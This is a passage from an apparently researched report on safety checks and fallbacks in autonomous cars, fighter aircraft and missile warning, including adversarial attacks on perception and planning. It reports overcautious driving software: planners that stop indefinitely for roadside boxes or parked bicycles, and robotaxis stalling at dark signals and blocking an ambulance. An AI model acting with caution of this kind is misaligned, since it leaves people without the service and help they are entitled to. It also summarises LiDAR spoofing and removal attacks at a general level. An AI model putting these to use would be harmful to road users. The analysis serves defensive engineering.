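Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, states more clearly which system takes precedence. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

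However, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Even if the limits are fixed, at least some of the software that applies them is learned, so engineers cannot verify it as they could a formula for braking distance.

The checker may also depend on the model it checks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned component called the World Decoder generates paths for the car and also produces signals for validating them. If the decoder overlooks a pedestrian, both the path and the check could be wrong. Synergistic Simplex forbids this kind of sharing. Waymo does not explain how much its checker relies on these signals, and the checker may also use other information.

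Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the places where it operates. This figure covers the whole system in ordinary traffic, so it does not measure how many crashes the validation layer prevented or how the layer would perform under attack.

### Mobileye's minimum distance

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has published its central rule in full. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It defines the minimum safe distance behind another car as

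*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*_f²/2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

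Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

If the gap falls below 22 metres, the rear car must brake. As long as the assumptions hold, it will not hit the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as it can.

The safe distance depends heavily on the constants chosen. If the designer assumes that the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the distance rises to 40 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of that size. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the assumptions that models like RSS should make about other road users, but leaves the values to developers and regulators.

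RSS governs driving decisions and assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. If an attacker makes a car detect a false stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, the car brakes because the formula requires a gap of 47 metres. If the attacker hides a real vehicle instead, RSS has no distance to check.

Mobileye therefore relies on redundancy to protect perception. In its driverless system, one set of software uses only cameras and another uses radar and LiDAR. The company has also published a rule for settling disagreements, called Primary–Guardian–Fallback. A primary system makes a judgement, such as where the lane runs, and a guardian checks it. The car uses the primary system's judgement if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise.

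With this rule, a single failure does no harm. If the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its judgement and the fallback takes over. If the guardian rejects a correct judgement, the fallback is still right. If the three fail independently, each in one case in a thousand, at least two fail in about three cases in a million. An attacker who can fool two of them with one object removes most of this protection.

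### The case against hand-written rules

Other developers want far fewer rules. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driving software described a single neural network "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a car choosing between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A rule against crossing the centre line is wrong on some roads, and nobody can list all the exceptions.

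Companies that keep a separate check make similar arguments. Waymo wants data "rather than brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant to its models. TechInformed reported that Huang described the change in computing in the keynote as "you no longer program the software — you train it". NVIDIA's safety report says that end-to-end driving avoids "overcomplicated pipelines".

Hardly anyone still wants to write rules for every driving decision, but there is still disagreement over whether a learned driver also needs a separate check while it is on the road. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar". Axios notes that strict safety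 standards would also favour Waymo commercially, because of its long head start.

The need for exceptions is a bigger problem for rules that drive the car than for rules that only veto a command. A veto on driving into solid objects does not need a list of exceptions, but vetoes based on traffic law do need them, for example when a police officer waves cars through a red light. Removing the rules also does not remove the weaknesses of neural networks. For example, the screen that steered simulated cars off their routes worked against end-to-end driving models.

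### An aircraft that pulls itself up

Rules that take control have succeeded most clearly in fighter aircraft, where they override a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The US Air Force attributed about a quarter of its F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

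The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed by Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Its software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. When the predicted path touches the margin, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

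A simplified calculation shows when an automatic recovery must begin. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30° and 250 metres per second and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres of height during the roll. In a 5 g pull-up, roughly 4 g is left to curve the flight path after supporting the aircraft's weight, so the radius is 250²/(4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres. Levelling out then takes another 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) = 213 metres of height. The recovery must therefore begin about 340 metres above the safety margin, or about 1,000 metres above it in a 60° dive.

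The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. Pilots would probably switch off a system that often interfered with deliberate low flying, even if it would prevent more crashes in theory.

By the early 2020s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had been credited with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed until Auto GCAS pulled it up. Such cases are unusually good evidence that the system works, because flight recordings document them and an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. The number of saves does not show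 how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a car's fallback. The ground does not move, climbing (unlike hard braking in traffic) is nearly always safe, and the system needs a map rather than a classifier. But the map helps only if the system has the aircraft's correct position. The F-16's terrain system locates the aircraft by matching measured heights above the ground to the stored map, so a forged satellite-navigation signal alone should not easily mislead it. Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft or new masts that are missing from the map.

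### Two kinds of evidence for a missile launch

Acting on a false missile warning could be catastrophic, so the main rule concerns what counts as sufficient evidence. The US practice, called dual phenomenology, is to confirm an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, when it rises into their view.

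Official documents on this practice are rare. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored US Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which the military may since have replaced. The instruction measures warning coverage by the ability of infrared sensors and radar to detect the same launches. Each kind of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area and red if it covers less than 25%. These ratings show commanders where a second source may be unavailable.

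Under the instruction, warnings to national leaders of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". Short-range missiles reach troops in the field so quickly that their commanders prefer an early report and accept more false ones. Setting a detector's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off, and the balance differs here because false and missed warnings have different consequences in the two settings. The instruction also states that adjusting the system can never eliminate false reports, and it lists the aurora and solar glare as sources of noise.

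In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight and clouds for missiles and reported that the US had launched five. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack. According to Messmer (2025) in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he doubted the alert because the system was new and a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles.

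The satellite recorded sunlight reflected from clouds, and the system mistook it for missiles. Nobody had attacked the system, and machine learning was not involved. A second infrared satellite might have helped by viewing the clouds from another angle, but radar was a stronger check because sunlight on a cloud does not produce a missile-like radar echo. Soviet ground radars showed no missiles.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning computers and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and found that none had detected a launch. They could tell that the alarm was false because the original measurements were still available separately from the computers' combined picture.

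The value of a second sensor depends on how often both fail for the same reason. Suppose the infrared system and the radar system each raise one false alarm a month, and two alarms count as confirmation if they occur within 30 minutes of each other. If the causes are unrelated, a false confirmation happens by chance about once in 60 years. If just 1% of the false alarms have a shared cause, it happens about once in seven years. In this example, reducing shared causes prevents many more false confirmations than improving either sensor.

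### What merged data could hide

Any system that combines sensor data before people see it could create such a shared cause. Richter and Tom make this argument about China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The US Defense Department assesses that China has both infrared warning satellites and large radars, so it has the equipment for two-sensor confirmation. But Chinese researchers, some linked to the military, have published machine-learning methods for merging data from several sensors into one verdict. Officers who receive only that verdict may be unable to tell which sensor detected what.

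Merging sensor scores before applying the rule can weaken it. Suppose each sensor gives a score from 0 to 1, and the rule requires both scores to exceed 0.8. An infrared score of 0.99 and a radar score of 0.65 fail the test. If software averages the scores first, the result is 0.82, which passes because the erroneously high infrared score makes up for the weak radar score. LoGoNet, which merges camera and LiDAR data without checking that they agree, has a similar weakness.

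Merging sensor data can reduce the effect of noise, produce an answer sooner and let the system keep working if one sensor fails. Richter and Tom accept this, and they point out that a country could merge its data and still require two separate confirmations. For instance, the merged result could be used only as advice, while separate software judged each sensor's data.

Their conclusion that China probably lacks this safeguard is much less certain than the general argument. They infer it from technical papers and the scarcity of public discussion about safeguards, and they acknowledge that high confidence is impossible. Research on merging data does not prove that the military uses merged data to decide on a nuclear response. A secret safeguard would also leave little trace in journals.

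Claims about AI in nuclear warning more generally are also mostly forecasts. Messmer suggests that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, but that a neural network could raise a false alarm that nobody can explain in time. She also notes that there is little data from nuclear crises for training. Her concern fits the evidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it describes a possible system rather than a documented one. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment does not prevent software from shaping the evidence those humans receive.

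### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may, but need not, achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not set a required level of robust accuracy.

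These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, part of the "digital omnibus", delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as safety software for managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws.

Even then, Article 15 will not directly cover the systems described above. Cars and civil aircraft have their own approval laws, and the Act only obliges the EU to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military purposes.

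The main safety standards for cars cover different causes of unsafe behaviour. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. NVIDIA's safety report interprets it as requiring a Level 2 system to detect a failure and return control to the driver, and a Level 3 or 4 system to keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a controlled stop. At Level 3, the car drives itself but can ask a person to take over.

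ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. It leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. A sticker that fools a classifier does not fall clearly under either one, because an attacker is exploiting a performance weakness. None of the three standards requires the fallback to be rule-based.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which should not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 while braking at that limit. The delay gives a distracted driver time to react, but the car must still be able to perceive the road during it. The regulation allows an immediate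 manoeuvre after a severe failure, which helps only if the car detects that its sensor data are false.

Civil aviation has stricter general requirements. US and European rules for large aeroplanes require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate that rate for a neural network, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, therefore takes the same approach as Simplex, in which only the monitor and the fallback must meet the required level of assurance.

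## When the fallback fails or becomes the target

A fallback protects a car from an attack only if it receives accurate data when the classifier is wrong, its action is safe where the car is, and an attacker gains nothing by triggering it. Each condition can fail even if the fallback has no bugs.

### Correct rules and false data

Perception Simplex would still brake for the broken-down van if a paint pattern hid it from the camera detector. If an attacker instead removes the van's points from the LiDAR data, the geometric algorithm correctly applies its rule to false data and finds no obstacle.

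Cao (2022) tested the removal method that places false echoes too close to the sensor in *You Can't See Me*. With slow-moving vehicles, it had a 92.7% success rate at removing 90% of a target's points. *Navigating Threats* reports that existing defences against spoofing and object hiding did not stop it. Later removal attacks worked at 60 km/h.

A geometric algorithm might still find part of the van from the remaining tenth of the points, but the proof no longer applies because it assumes true distances.

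A stricter rule could treat missing data as a danger and let the car drive only where it has measured road. Removing the van's points leaves a gap in the measured road, so the car would stop before the gap. Newer LiDARs make it difficult for an attacker to fill the gap with false road points. But wet roads also leave gaps, so the car would often stop unnecessarily in the rain.

Bansal and colleagues designed Perception Simplex with ordinary failures in mind. They list four fatal crashes, all with public investigation reports, in which the driving software failed to detect an obstacle in the car's path or ignored it. None of these crashes was an attack, and a reliable check for solid objects could have helped in all four.

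### Which attacks a second sensor would catch

The table sorts attacks from earlier sections by whether a simple check based on geometry or physics should reveal them. The entries follow from how the sensors work and are not test results.

| Attack | Check on the same sensor | Check on a different sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Paint or a patch hides a car from a camera detector | Unreliable, because one image does not record depth | LiDAR or radar measures the car |
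| A projector shows a pedestrian on the road | Unreliable, for the same reason | LiDAR measures a flat road |
| A 3D-printed shape evades camera and LiDAR detectors | LiDAR geometry shows a solid object | Radar may detect it, depending on the material |
| A few false LiDAR points imitate a car | Beams pass through the supposed car | The camera image shows an empty road |
| False pulses remove a car from the LiDAR data | Fails, unless the rule reacts to gaps | Camera or radar still measures the car |
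| False LiDAR points appear behind a real car | Fails | Radar gives the true distance, but one camera does not |
| Matching false signals reach the camera and the LiDAR | Fails | Radar finds nothing |
| A transmitter forges the satellite position | Fails | Inertial sensors reveal a sudden jump |
| A sticker hides a stop sign at an empty junction | Fails | Fails, because LiDAR and radar cannot read signs |

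A stored map could reveal the missing stop sign, as long as the car's calculated position is correct.

LiDAR can prevent a needless stop for the projected pedestrian only if the designer allows it to cancel braking triggered by the camera. An attacker who removes a real pedestrian from the LiDAR data could then cancel necessary braking.

A backup on a different sensor may also be less accurate. Bansal and colleagues chose LiDAR partly because its distance error grows in proportion to distance. The error of a stereo camera, which compares images from two viewpoints, grows with the square of distance. If both are off by 10 centimetres at 10 metres, the LiDAR is off by 50 centimetres at 50 metres and the stereo camera by 2.5 metres. A proven stereo backup would need a larger safety margin, and so a lower speed limit.

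### Rule-based braking with false detections

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated what happens when simple braking rules receive false detections. An emergency-braking controller braked when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, fell below 1.2 seconds. A cruise controller kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Both relied on a list of objects produced by a LiDAR detector and a tracker.

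The researchers changed the list directly, by deleting real vehicles, adding false ones or shifting distances, rather than simulating lasers or adversarial objects. Their results therefore show what the controllers do after an attack has succeeded, not how often an attack would succeed.

When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. Without the error, it never crashed in that scenario. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

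False vehicles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of the highway runs in which they appeared. In 72.6% of those cases, the false vehicle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections came and went in alternate frames, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs.

The study is better evidence of how these rules fail than of how often they would, because its percentages depend on a simple tracker and on which errors the researchers chose to inject. Many trackers would keep track of a vehicle through a gap of 0.4 seconds, so a complete driving system would probably crash less often. The baseline figures are also puzzling, because emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of runs without injected errors, although the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, well above the trigger. Either the controller's estimates were much lower than the true values or the description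 is incomplete.

### The price of waiting

The obvious remedy for brief phantoms is to delay braking until the detection persists. When Ganiuly and colleagues required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking, false braking fell by 63.7%.

A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 9 metres during a 0.3-second wait. Whether that delay is safe depends on how much room the car has. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 56 metres to stop, so a car that detects a stationary van 80 metres ahead can wait and still stop in time.

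The emergency rule in the simulation acts much later, at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. A stationary van is then 36 metres away, and the car can no longer avoid a crash. The car hits the van at 18 metres per second if it brakes immediately, or at 21.6 metres per second, with 44% more energy, if it waits another 0.3 seconds. The delay matters much less when the vehicle ahead is moving. If the gap closes at 5 metres per second, it shrinks by only 1.5 metres during the wait.

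An attacker who knows about the persistence rule can keep the phantom in place for longer. Laser attacks have lasted many seconds, and the researchers chose to use short phantoms in this study. The rule is therefore better at rejecting accidental flickers than at stopping a capable attacker.

Unnecessary braking also endangers the car behind. Suppose it follows 36 metres back at the same 30 metres per second. The front car brakes to a halt in 56 metres. The driver behind travels 45 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time, then another 75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, for a total of 120 metres. The cars collide because the driver needed a gap of 64 metres. If the front car had released its brakes when the phantom vanished after 0.3 seconds, it would have lost only 2.4 metres per second. Ganiuly and colleagues describe emergency braking as typically irreversible once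 it has begun, which makes even a very short phantom dangerous.

### Where a stop is safe

The 2026 review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes fallbacks that continue the journey from those that end it, for example by stopping on the shoulder. It notes that a fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the designer assumed.

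Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, compared the two kinds of fallback in a traffic simulation. An attacker flooded a junction with junk radio messages, which stopped automated cars from receiving messages about when the light would change. This attacks communication rather than perception, but it triggers the same sort of fallback. One version stopped the car gently before the stop line, while the other let it carry on using its own sensors.

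The attack increased red-light running by a factor of 1.7 with the version that kept driving, but caused no significant increase with the version that stopped. The comparison disadvantages the first version, because the simulated cars could not tell without the messages that the light was red, whereas a real car has cameras. It also favours the second, because other drivers expect vehicles to stop at a stop line. On a motorway, the result could easily be the reverse.

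The cars often lost the messages even without an attacker. When 90% of vehicles were automated, they crowded the radio channel so badly that only 26% of messages arrived. For a given rate of lost messages, the cars ran red lights about equally often whether congestion or the attacker caused the losses.

### Cardboard boxes and parked bicycles

An attacker may want the car to stop, because a stopped car can block a fire station's driveway, cause a traffic jam or embarrass the attacker's competitor. If the car's rules are cautious enough, the attacker can make it stop without deceiving a sensor or a classifier.

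*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searched for rules of this kind in the planners of Apollo and Autoware. Its software placed ordinary objects where a human driver would continue, and adjusted them until the planner failed to do so. The planner received each object's true position and type, so any mistake came from the planner. The search found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently.

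One flaw came from Apollo's rule of keeping 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object at the roadside. If boxes stand just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates that 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres remain. The car is 2.11 metres wide including its mirrors, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked.

Autoware used a margin of 1.2 metres. In simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two boxes that were clearly off the road and was still there 30 minutes later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. In a car park test, a person drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and the researchers ran Autoware's software on the LiDAR data. The planner's output was a stop command in every frame.

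At a junction with stop signs on all sides, Apollo waited for vehicles that had arrived first. It treated bicycles within five metres of the centre of a lane as waiting vehicles, even if they were parked, so two parked bicycles kept the car waiting indefinitely.

A detector of unusual inputs would flag little here, and a second sensor would only confirm that the boxes are real. Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws to a likely programming bug and the other eight to excessive caution. Those eight are harder to fix, because a smaller margin may cause the crashes it was meant to prevent. The software is several years old and the search required its source code, so the results do not show which commercial cars have such flaws.

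### Cones on robotaxis

The San Francisco activists who put traffic cones on driverless taxis in 2023 exploited the same weakness without studying any code. KQED, a public broadcaster, attributed dozens of such incidents to a group called Safe Street Rebel. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night. They reached their third and last target a little over an hour after meeting.

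The "Week of Cone" campaign had a political aim. Fortune (2023) reported that it took place shortly before a state regulator was due to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could expand their services. The activists said the companies' cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and they immobilised cars in protest.

Stopping is a sensible response to a solid object on the bonnet, but it became a weakness because the car could not remove the cone and had no other safe action. Anyone can stop a robotaxi with a cone picked up from the street, whereas the equipment for the LiDAR removal attack at 60 km/h cost thousands of dollars.

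### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. This change in conditions triggered the same cautious behaviour in hundreds of self-driving cars at once, although nobody had attacked them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road.

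The best public figures are in the filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars were in the affected area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, almost twice per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, so people may have had to retrieve it in the other 64 or so. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, but it also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars.

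One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others hindered crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's records list three cases that affected the fire department. SFMTA believes its own records miss many other incidents, and it acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

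Experts disagree about what went wrong. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo could not support so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, criticises the standard definition of a safe stop. He has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum requirement, so that pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not does not count as reaching a minimal-risk condition.

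Both criticisms fit the evidence. A single car that waits a minute at a dark junction does little harm, and its designer could reasonably call that cautious. When hundreds of cars do so, they block ambulances and, as Smith observed, each other. A safety test that examines one car at a time would not reveal this.

### Responding in proportion

A car can slow down gently while it gathers more evidence about a doubtful object, instead of ignoring the object or making an emergency stop. The table compares three responses at 30 metres per second during the 0.3 seconds that a three-frame rule takes. After that, the car brakes fully at 8 metres per second squared if the object is real, or releases the brakes if it is a phantom.

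| Response while checking | Total stopping distance if the object is real | Speed lost to a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | 65 m | none |
| Gentle braking at 3 m/s² | 62 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Full braking at 8 m/s² | 56 m | 2.4 m/s |

Gentle braking recovers more than a third of the 9 metres lost by waiting, and a driver behind would hardly notice it. It also leaves the attacker less to gain, because a phantom slows the journey slightly instead of blocking the road.

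Ganiuly and colleagues tested a related rule that slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. Highway crashes after the vehicle ahead vanished from the detections fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, while average travel time rose by only 6.8%. The rule can work only if the attack makes detections unstable, so an attack that hides a vehicle from the start and never lets it reappear would not trigger it.

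Wan and colleagues also suggest varying safety margins with speed. If Apollo reduced its margin from 0.4 to 0.2 metres at walking pace, it would calculate 2.3 metres of free space between the boxes, enough for a car 2.11 metres wide. An attacker could move the boxes closer together, but the boxes would then stand in the lane and look like an obstruction to everyone. Wan and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they note that a good one would have to account for road conditions and vehicle size.

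In a vehicle with different kinds of sensors, a designer could let any single sensor trigger gentle braking but require either a second sensor or a longer-lasting detection for an emergency stop. This limits the harm from a car that LiDAR falsely detects. It also delays full braking for a real pedestrian whom only one sensor detects, so the designer must decide how long a single sensor's detection has to last before it triggers an emergency stop.

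### Limits on how often the fallback may act

Another response is to limit the fallback, for instance to one emergency stop every ten minutes. This prevents an attacker from making the car brake repeatedly. But the attacker can use up the allowance with a phantom, and the car will then fail to brake for a real pedestrian who appears before the ten minutes are up. Uber's one-second "action suppression" was a milder restriction.

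Time limits have a similar difficulty. Apollo already had timeouts to keep it from waiting indefinitely at a stop sign, but Wan and colleagues found that two parked bicycles could defeat them all.

It seems safer for the car to slow down after repeated false alarms but keep its full ability to brake. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres, and waiting 0.3 seconds before braking adds only 3 metres. The car can therefore examine each doubtful object for longer without giving up the protection of its brakes. An attacker can still force it to drive slowly, which is a nuisance on a city street but a hazard on a motorway, where the car should leave at the next exit if it can.

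### Remote staff and whole fleets

A person looking at the camera images can often tell in seconds that two boxes beside the road are harmless. Remote staff therefore work well when one car needs help, but much less well when many cars need it for the same reason.

Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On an ordinary day each car needs help once every ten hours, which keeps fewer than two workers busy. During a power cut, each car drives for 15 minutes before it reaches a junction where it needs help. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute, so only about 20 × 15 = 300 cars are moving at any time. The other 500 stand still, and each waits about 25 minutes. With 50 workers there would be almost no queue.

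These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker supports. The example shows why a remote staff with more than ten times the capacity needed on a normal day can still be overwhelmed. An attacker who found one trigger that affected many cars could cause the same backlog deliberately.

The connection may also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Remote advice is sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier case in which traffic cones that were not blocking the road confused a Waymo car. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

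Waymo's main response was to reduce how often its cars need help. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals do not have to ask. This gives each car information it lacks on its own. A signal that looks dark during a known power cut is probably dark for everyone, but at any other time the camera might not be seeing it properly, and drivers on the other road might have a green light. The message therefore needs protection, because a forged one could stop cars across a city from asking for help when a signal only looks dark.

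A company can also take its cars off the road. Campbell (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, that Waymo had suspended service after cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo announced a pause before forecast storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). An early pause avoids stranding cars in traffic, but it works only for predictable events.

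Reducing caution has its own risks. In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the state cited repeated incidents of this kind. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. There is no reported link to the update for power cuts, but these cars kept going where they should have stopped, which is the opposite mistake from waiting at dark signals.
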